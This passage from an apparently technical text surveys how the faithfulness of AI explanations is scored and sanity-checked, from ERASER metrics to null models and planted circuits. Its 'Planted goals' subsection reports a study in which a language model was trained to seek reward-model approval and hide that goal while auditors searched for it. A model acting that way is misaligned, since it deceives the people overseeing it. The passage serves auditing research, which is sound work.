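Researchers can check these explanations against chemistry, an outside check that is mostly missing for language models. If they label a direction in a protein model "charge", they can use physics to predict what should happen when they change it. Strands with the same charge should move apart, and if they move together, the label is wrong. No comparable law determines how text should change when researchers alter a feature labelled "sarcasm" in a language model. Predicted structures also have to obey rules that do not depend on anyone's judgement. For example, neighbouring residues must be about 3.8 ångströms apart, and atoms cannot overlap.

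A model's prediction can agree with physics even if the model did not use physics. Real proteins obey physical laws, so a model that simply recalled similar structures would usually obey them too. A faithful explanation can also contradict chemistry. "ATP is here because it binds here in related proteins" does not explain well why ATP binds, but it may correctly explain why the model put it there.

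Suppose someone says AlphaFold 3 places ATP where it does in CDK2 because ATP is attracted to the positively charged lysine at position 33. That attraction may well exist in the real protein, which makes the explanation plausible. To test whether it is also faithful to the model, an investigator could replace that lysine in both the sequence and the alignment, then rerun the model with the same random seed. If ATP stays where it was, the investigator should also replace the lysine at position 129, in case either lysine alone is enough. If ATP still doesn't move, attraction to these lysines doesn't explain the model's prediction, even if it helps hold ATP in the real enzyme.

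## Scoring an explanation for faithfulness

Replacing a lysine and rerunning AlphaFold 3 tests one claim about one prediction. To compare many explanations, or to choose between explanation methods, researchers turn such tests into scores. For most scores, they remove or alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes. The scores are based on different assumptions about what an explanation means, so two standard scores can rank the same two explanations differently for faithfulness.

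The classifier that reads the words A, B and C is small enough to show this exactly. These are its scores again:

| Words kept | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

### Scores for a list of important parts

The simplest explanation names some parts of the input as important. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for such a list. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. To score faithfulness rather than plausibility, the team ignored the human markings and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer falls when the named parts *R* are missing, or when nothing else is left:

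comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the parts the explanation names, so a large fall in the model's predicted probability is good when those parts are removed. Sufficiency tests whether those parts are enough to produce the output, so a small fall is good when only they are kept.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
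|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |

For a single word, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out value, so it ranks "C" above "A", whereas sufficiency ranks "A" above "C" because A alone takes the score most of the way to 0.90. The best choice of words also depends on the length of the list. C has the best comprehensiveness of any single word, but the best pair is A and B. DeYoung and colleagues reduce this dependence by averaging over lists that contain the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They described the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question, and instead of a leaderboard they published a "results board" that favours no single score.

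### Scores for numerical attributions

The numbers in an attribution allow a stricter test. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the numbers to predict how much the output will change, then measure the squared error:

infidelity = average over *I* of ( Σ *I*ᵢφᵢ − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)] )²

Here φᵢ is the attribution of part *i* and *I* is a change to the input. When the change removes words, *I*ᵢ is 1 for each removed word and 0 for the rest, so the predicted change in the output is the sum of the removed words' attributions. Infidelity treats the attributions as correct if these sums equal the actual changes in the output.

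For A, B and C, the leave-one-out values are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, and the Shapley values are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. Their predictions are:

| Words removed | Actual fall | Leave-one-out prediction | Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

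Even with the same model, text and formula, which method scores better depends on how many words the test removes at a time. If it removes one word, leave-one-out makes no errors and scores 0, while Shapley values score (0.25² + 0.25² + 0²)/3 = 0.042. If it removes two, leave-one-out scores (0.50² + 0² + 0²)/3 = 0.083 and Shapley values score (0² + 0.25² + 0.25²)/3 = 0.042.

Yeh and colleagues proved that which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity depends on how the test changes the input. Leave-one-out values have the lowest when the test removes one part at a time. Shapley values have the lowest when the test draws sets of parts with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, and the gradient has the lowest when the test changes one input by a tiny amount.

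An attribution can also have a perfect infidelity score and still be misleading. The values 0.30, 0.30 and −0.05 exactly predict the effects of all three two-word removals, so their infidelity on that test is 0. But they give C a negative value, even though adding C always raises the score by 0.20.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is more lenient. It removes random sets *S* of a fixed size and computes

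faithfulness correlation = corr( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*), Σ φᵢ for *i* in *S* )

The correlation tests only whether removing sets with larger attribution sums causes larger falls, so doubling every attribution changes the infidelity but not the correlation. In the example, leave-one-out has a correlation of 1 when the test removes single words and −1 when it removes pairs, and Shapley values have the reverse. The correlations are this extreme because there are only three removals of each size and two of them have the same effect. On a longer text they would be milder, but they would still depend on the set size.

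### Scores for a ranking

Many heat maps are useful mainly for their order, with the most important pixels first. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, introduced the deletion and insertion curves to test that order. Deletion removes pixels from the most important down and plots the model's score. Insertion starts from an image with nothing recognisable in it and restores the pixels in the same order. With *S*ₖ for the *k* highest-ranked of *n* parts, the areas under the two curves are:

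deletion = (1/*n*) Σ ½[ *f*(*x* without *S*ₖ₋₁) + *f*(*x* without *S*ₖ) ]

insertion = (1/*n*) Σ ½[ *f*(*S*ₖ₋₁ alone) + *f*(*S*ₖ alone) ]

Both sums run from *k* = 1 to *n*. Deletion tests whether removing parts in the ranked order lowers the output quickly, so a small area is good. Insertion tests whether adding them in that order restores the output quickly, so a large area is good. If the ranking is A, B, C, deletion lowers the classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.85, then 0.30, then 0.10, and the area is (0.875 + 0.575 + 0.20)/3 = 0.550.

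| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.550 | 0.617 |
| A, C, B | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| C, A, B | 0.617 | 0.550 |

The ranking A, C, B is the best of the three for insertion and the worst for deletion. Deletion lowers the output quickly only when both redundant words, A and B, are at the top of the ranking. A ranking does better on insertion if it puts one of them first and the other last, because adding the second raises the output by only 0.05.

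*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a similar conflict on images. Deletion favors maps that sharply pick out a few regions, while insertion favors those that spread importance more widely. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. This argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method also does best on deletion, and a full deletion curve ends at a blank image too.

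All of these scores also work for language models if *f* measures the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six language models in this way, though on only seven prompts.

### The choices inside every score

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that scores conflict because defining one requires settling questions that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. They divide every score into three choices: the comparisons (which altered inputs to compare with the original), the assessment (what counts in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (how to combine the results into one number). They rewrote eight existing scores in this form, and each rewritten version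 ranks all explanations exactly as the original does.

| Score | Comparisons | Counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen changes | Small squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size replaced | Larger sums go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named parts removed | Large fall | One comparison |
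| AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | More and more top-ranked parts replaced | Large falls | Average |
| PGI (prediction gap on important features) | Noise in the top-ranked parts | Large change, up or down | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only named parts kept | Small fall | One comparison |
| Insertion | More and more top-ranked parts restored | High scores | Average |
| PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | Noise in all the other parts | Small change, up or down | Average |

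The table shows small differences between the measures. AOPC and PGI both disturb the top-ranked parts, but when a disturbance raises the model's score, AOPC counts it against the explanation and PGI counts it in favour. The two infidelity tests on the three-word example use the same assessment and aggregation and differ only in their comparisons.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Their model reads four features and scores the full input at 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For three attributions, with the two highest-ranked features as the named parts, the results are:

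| Attribution | Named parts | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each score has a different winner. The proof does not depend on an erratic model, since adding a feature never lowers this model's score.

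From this they conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but an explanation such as "the word A" leaves the claim unclear. It could mean that the answer depends on A or that A is enough to produce it, and in the three-word example the second claim is much closer to the truth. Once someone specifies the claim, the question of faithfulness has a definite answer. Shanklin and colleagues want the explanation's purpose to determine the claim. A moderator who wants to know which words to delete from a post needs a claim about dependence, while one who wants a short quotation that justifies the decision needs a claim about sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues work through the case of the notices that American lenders send to people they refuse credit.

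### Altered inputs and retraining

Other researchers see much of the disagreement as measurement error, which better tests would remove. They worry mainly that removing parts of an input makes it unlike anything the model saw in training. When a photograph has thousands of grey pixels, or a sentence is missing its verb, the score may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost information the model relied on.

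Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was evidently still there, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar inputs.

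Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), makes the altered inputs familiar:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method.

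The team checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, by removing inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until the informative inputs were being removed. On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

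However, the retrained network is not the one that the attribution explains. If every text lost the word A, a retrained classifier could learn to rely entirely on B, and accuracy would hardly change even if the original had relied on A. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest removing increasing amounts of the input, because accuracy should drop sharply once a whole redundant group is gone.

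The amount of training required is a greater obstacle. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, training five networks for each combination, or about 1,350 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, and used a dataset of small images because that many runs on ImageNet were not feasible. For a large language model, even one extra training run is a major expense.

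### Better tests and their own biases

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, traced conflicts between pixel-removal tests to an error in which the shape of the removed area can reveal what the image shows. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a network may still recognise a bird. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills the gap so that its outline is harder to detect. It does not need retraining, which saves up to 99 per cent of the computation. It also makes different tests agree more often, which is good evidence that some of the disagreement was due to error.

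Faithfulness tests can agree because they share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the model nor the picture, so it cannot add information about what the model did. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

Blurred maps probably score better because they remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, the team removed half of each picture at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed single pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one rectangle. Neither removal used any knowledge of the model, yet the rectangle would score as far more faithful on ROAR. A blurred map may therefore beat other maps on ROAR or ROAD because of its shape.

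Tests on text have a comparable fault. To avoid deleting words outright, some researchers use "soft" scores, which blank out each word's embedding at random. A word with an attribution of 0.8 survives 80 per cent of the time. With Δ for the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the change, the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are:

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ_blank − Δ_kept) / Δ_blank

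Soft-NC = Δ_removed / Δ_blank

Δ_blank is the effect of blanking every word. Δ_kept is the effect when each word survives with a probability equal to its attribution, and Δ_removed is the effect when each word survives with a probability of 1 minus its attribution. Higher is better for both scores.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can raise its Soft-NS by giving every word a higher attribution score, because more of the text is then kept. On film reviews, random attributions kept an average of 80 words and scored 0.132, while DeepLIFT kept 20 and scored 0.087. Random attributions scored higher than every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

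Their correction raises all of a method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share π of the words:

(1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ^α = π

Here *m* is the number of words and *s*ᵢ is the attribution of word *i*, scaled between 0 and 1. For example, attributions of 0.64 and 0.36 keep half the words on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.8 and 0.6, which keep 70 per cent. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

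After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency score on both language models in the main comparison, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random attributions still beat two of the eight real methods on one model and three on the other. Most methods did better than random only when the test kept more than half the words.

Huang and Chan's own method had the best average for comprehensiveness on both models, but on one model its lead depended on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, without which it would have come fourth. On that dataset, the methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40, which means removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them. Scores that high suggest the partly blanked texts were confusing the model. Huang and Chan accept that blanked embeddings may still differ from natural text, so the correction addresses the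 number of surviving words but not the unfamiliar inputs.

### How much of the disagreement is error

The eight scores in the three-word example are exact, and both tests use them, yet "C" ranks first on comprehensiveness and "A" ranks first on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues are right that no improvement in technique could reconcile the two tests, because the output depends more on "C", while "A" comes closer to being enough on its own.

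The error view is stronger when two tests aim at the same claim. If two researchers both ask whether the output depends on certain pixels, and get different answers because one fills the gaps with grey and the other with a blur, at least one test is probably poor. The bias that Huang and Chan found is also an error, since nobody who chooses a sufficiency score means to reward high numbers for their own sake. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including what replaces a removed part, could be a matter either of error or of what the explanation claims.

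They conclude that the eight scores share one standard of accuracy, but their framework covers only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes ROAR and would also exclude interventions on a network's activations. A researcher who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the internal computation would reject the shared standard, and the eight reconstructions do not address that objection.

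This distinction affects how to handle conflicting results. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates attribution methods across many settings and pools the results. Pooling is sensible if the settings are noisy measurements of one quantity. If some settings test dependence and others test sufficiency, a pooled ranking doesn't show how the methods compare on either one.

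When two measures of faithfulness conflict, it can be hard to tell whether they tested different claims or tested the same claim badly. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail measures to explanations that language models wrote for common-sense questions. Averaged over four models, the measures disagreed on 48 per cent of the questions. In 31 per cent of those conflicts, the usually stricter measure passed an explanation that the other failed, so a difference in strictness cannot be the whole reason. The counts alone are not enough to determine which kind of conflict occurred.

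Accepting several legitimate scores also lets a supplier run all of them and publish only the one that most favors its explanation. Anyone judging a faithfulness score should therefore ask what claim it tests, why that claim suits the purpose, and whether the supplier chose the score before seeing the results.

### What the toolkits standardise

Papers sometimes use the same score name for different formulas. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original probability, so explanation C would score 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 instead of 0.20. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps DeYoung and colleagues' two names, calculating "sufficiency" by removing the top word and "comprehensiveness" by removing everything else, so the "sufficiency" of A would be 0.05 instead of 0.25.

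Shared software reduces this confusion. Quantus, a toolkit for several kinds of data, sorts its scores into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic scores. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for multimodal models, adopts the same groups. PGI and PGU come from OpenXAI. EvalxNLP, which Dhaini and colleagues built for text classifiers, offers four scores for faithfulness, three for plausibility and two for complexity. It uses soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency because its developers consider outright deletion inaccurate. Those versions also blank words at random, with probabilities based on the words' attributions, so they may have the bias that Huang and Chan found.

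These toolkits standardise the code, so two people who run the same function with the same settings on the same model should get the same number, apart from random variation. The user still has to decide which score suits the claim, what to substitute for a removed part, how many parts count as important, and what to do when the scores conflict. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

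*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses the Quantus software to compare its method, SplitCAM, with an older one, LayerCAM, on an image classifier. Two of the scores, selectivity and pixel flipping, disagreed about which method was better, although both follow the model's output as the software removes the highest-ranked parts of a picture. Selectivity favoured SplitCAM (2.727 to 2.792, lower is better), while pixel flipping favoured LayerCAM (0.317 to 0.300, higher is better). The paper reports that its methods improve on the state of the art in every category of score it used, which is compatible with the pixel-flipping result because a category can contain several scores.

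The same results include a random map as a control. Integrated gradients beat it on pixel flipping, by 0.262 to 0.203, but clearly lost to it on selectivity, by 4.838 to 3.570. A user who relied on only one of these scores would conclude either that integrated gradients had found something real about this classifier or that it was worse than a random map.

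## Testing the methods and the scores themselves

When integrated gradients scores worse than a random map, either the method or the score may be at fault, and the comparison alone can't show which. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where they already know what a good method should report. They can run a method on a null model, which has learned nothing that needs explaining, or on a model whose mechanism they planted. They can also set shared tasks that test every method on the same models and data, using the same scores.

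### Null models

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the randomised-weight check for heat maps that explain image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, block by block from output to input, and recomputed the heat map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model.

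In a second check, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A network trained this way does no better than chance on new images. Yet the guided backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so it looked like a sensible explanation even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

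Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With random weights in several blocks, its map still showed the outline of a bird, and ranking the pixels by the size of their scores still gave a similar order. When the ranking also took the scores' signs into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, a change that anyone comparing the maps by eye would have missed. The method multiplies each gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network does.

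*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the check. If a picture contains only one object, maps for very different networks may all highlight it. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects and networks trained to label one or the other. Guided backpropagation passes this version, so its failure on the original check does not prove that its maps are always independent of the model. The paper still accepts the principle behind the check that nobody should explain a model with a map that doesn't depend on it.

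Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. A language model described each SAE feature, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. In many settings the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially with the larger models.

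The scoring procedure itself worked, since scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it appeared. A network with fixed random weights still processes the word "river" consistently, so an SAE can find a "river" feature even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Features that merely repeat the input can therefore get high interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they kept responding to one token or a few.

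Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. One had fixed random feature directions, and another had a fixed random encoder, the part that determines which inputs activate a feature. In the third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The headline comparison is:

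| Measure (higher is better) | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through the features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs were only partly random, because the rest of each one trained normally. Even with the cosine limit of 0.8, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can move until its cosine similarity to that feature is √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The experiment shows that four common measures barely distinguish a dictionary that was free to find the model's features from one that was not, but it does not show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

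#### A statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a routine statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for chance findings.

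The proposed test applies the same interpretability method to the real model and to *B* null models, such as copies with random weights, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

Suppose a probe is right 80 per cent of the time on a trained network, and at least as often on 7 of 100 random networks. Then *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to reach that threshold, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The test doesn't require retraining the original model, so it is practical even for large models.

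The paper tries this on BERT, a language model from 2018, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers significantly beat the random copies. Random networks do well here because the words often reveal the answer, and a random network preserves much of that information. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. But a probe's accuracy should count only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a probe on a random network.

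Some false explanations would pass the test. Suppose two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. An intervention can distinguish them. If the input is 0 and the investigator sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts every such result. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, instead of only the one the method returned.

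### Planted ground truth

Beating a null model rules out one kind of error but doesn't show that an explanation is right. To check that, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know, and the surest way to get one is to build it. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a Transformer, so researchers can compare the circuit that a method finds with the program. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. By default, they keep each variable in its own dimensions, so they don't test whether a method works when variables share dimensions, which is called superposition.

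InterpBench (2024) trains its networks to follow a known program. During training, the researchers copy an internal value from one input's run into another's, and train the network to give the output that the program would give after the same swap. They also swap values outside the intended circuit and train the network to keep its output unchanged. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the researchers still know which parts implement the program.

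Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network for their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which lets researchers compare planted and natural mechanisms on one task. The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On the planted circuit, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

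Nobody knows the true circuit in a natural model, so there the researchers measure behaviour. They build circuits of increasing size and calculate each one's faithfulness *f*, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit reproduces. With *k* for the proportion of connections kept, the circuit–model distance is:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

A distance of 0 means the circuits behave like the full model at every size. The methods in the table are all forms of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a connection carried a different value. That value can be an average over the dataset or come from a contrasting prompt. The last two rows add versions of integrated gradients. The figures are from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition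 based on MIB.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

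EAP with average values comes second on the planted circuit but is the worst of the four methods on every natural model. EAP-IG-inputs is the worst on the planted circuit but among the best on the natural models. The top method on the planted circuit also did well on the natural models, but the order of the other three changed. The scoring may be part of the reason, because on natural models the benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a contrasting prompt. This probably favours methods that search with the same kind of values.

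#### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues planted features instead of a circuit. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover the directions. When all the features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible.

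In real text, a few concepts are common and most are rare. When the artificial features followed that pattern, TopK recovered 43 per cent of them and the other three methods between 7 and 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. They recovered the common features and missed the rare ones. An explanation of an unusual output may depend on those rare features, and a good reconstruction score would not show that the SAE had missed them.

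#### Planted reasons

Faithfulness scores need testing, just as explanation methods do. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. A score that assigns numbers at random has a diagnosticity of 0.5.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extends this to written explanations with a benchmark called Causal Diagnosticity. Zaman and Srivastava edit two copies of a language model so that one treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good score should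 be higher for the first.

The best of the scores they tested, Filler Tokens, replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much the probability of the model's answer falls. On fact-checking questions like this one, its diagnosticity was 0.83 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.89 for Gemma-2. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, it was only 0.68 and 0.59. No other score did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The diagnosticity of simulatability, which tests whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer, stayed between 0.50 and 0.51. Simulatability gives only a pass or a fail, so most pairs probably tie. When the researchers reduced Filler Tokens to pass or fail, its diagnosticity on fact-checking with Qwen-2.5 also dropped, from 0.83 to 0.50.

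These results come from the final version of the paper, in the proceedings of the November 2025 EMNLP conference. That version gives half credit for a tie, while an earlier one gave no credit and ranked the scores differently.

The benchmark depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a set of analogies, and the researchers warn readers not to rely on the analogy results. Their main editing method states the false fact in the prompt, so a score could do well by detecting that an explanation agrees with the prompt, without measuring whether the model used that fact. Editing the weights instead made no significant difference except on fact-checking, where those edits often failed. The benchmark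 can't assess hint tests, because they require the model to write a new explanation each time.

#### Planted goals

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it predicted that reward models, the automated graders used in training, would rate highly, and to conceal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the goal, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its training data, did not find it.

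This test was realistic because the teams did not know what they were looking for. It also supports the view that access matters, but the successful teams had other tools and data too, so it can't show how much SAEs contributed.

A failure on a planted mechanism is stronger evidence than a success. If a method misses 91 per cent of the features researchers planted, there is little reason to trust it with features nobody knows about. A success may be partly due to how researchers planted the mechanism. They usually add a hidden goal or a false fact in one short burst, late in training or in the prompt, so it may be more compact than a habit that formed gradually alongside the network's other habits. They also plant only mechanisms they can describe, and a natural network may use some that they can't.

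### Comparison on shared tasks

Shared tasks make results comparable even when nobody knows the true mechanism. MIB has the broadest set of tasks for circuits, covering the sentence with Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The organisers score submitted circuits on data that the contestants have not seen.

Besides CMD, the benchmark has a score called CPR (circuit performance ratio), the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher when circuits include parts that help the model give the right answer. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the parts that work against the right answer can outperform the full model. For the Mary and John task on Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The method must have picked different parts for each score, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 would have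 a CMD of at least 2.20. Someone who receives "the circuit" for a behaviour should therefore ask whether it imitates the model or only does the task well.

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit part of the 2025 competition. One team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, which lowered CMD to 0.02 on GPT-2 for the Mary and John task. The same approach did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Another team averaged four methods and raised the best CPR among the attribution methods on GPT-2. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. Many combinations of method and model have no result, and the leaderboard remains open to new entries.

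MIB's other track tests whether a method can locate a concept inside the model. For example, the investigator copies the supposed "country" part of one city's representation into another's and checks whether the model's answers change as they should. On this test with Llama-3.1, the average success rate across layers was 50 per cent for SAE features and 53 per cent for the individual dimensions of the activation, which require no SAE. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions from examples of such swaps, reached 58 per cent. Two new versions with non-linear steps reached 70 per cent. But a sufficiently flexible method can compute a variable itself and so appear to find it in a model that does not contain it. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls for this reason. An obvious one would be to run the same methods on a randomised model.

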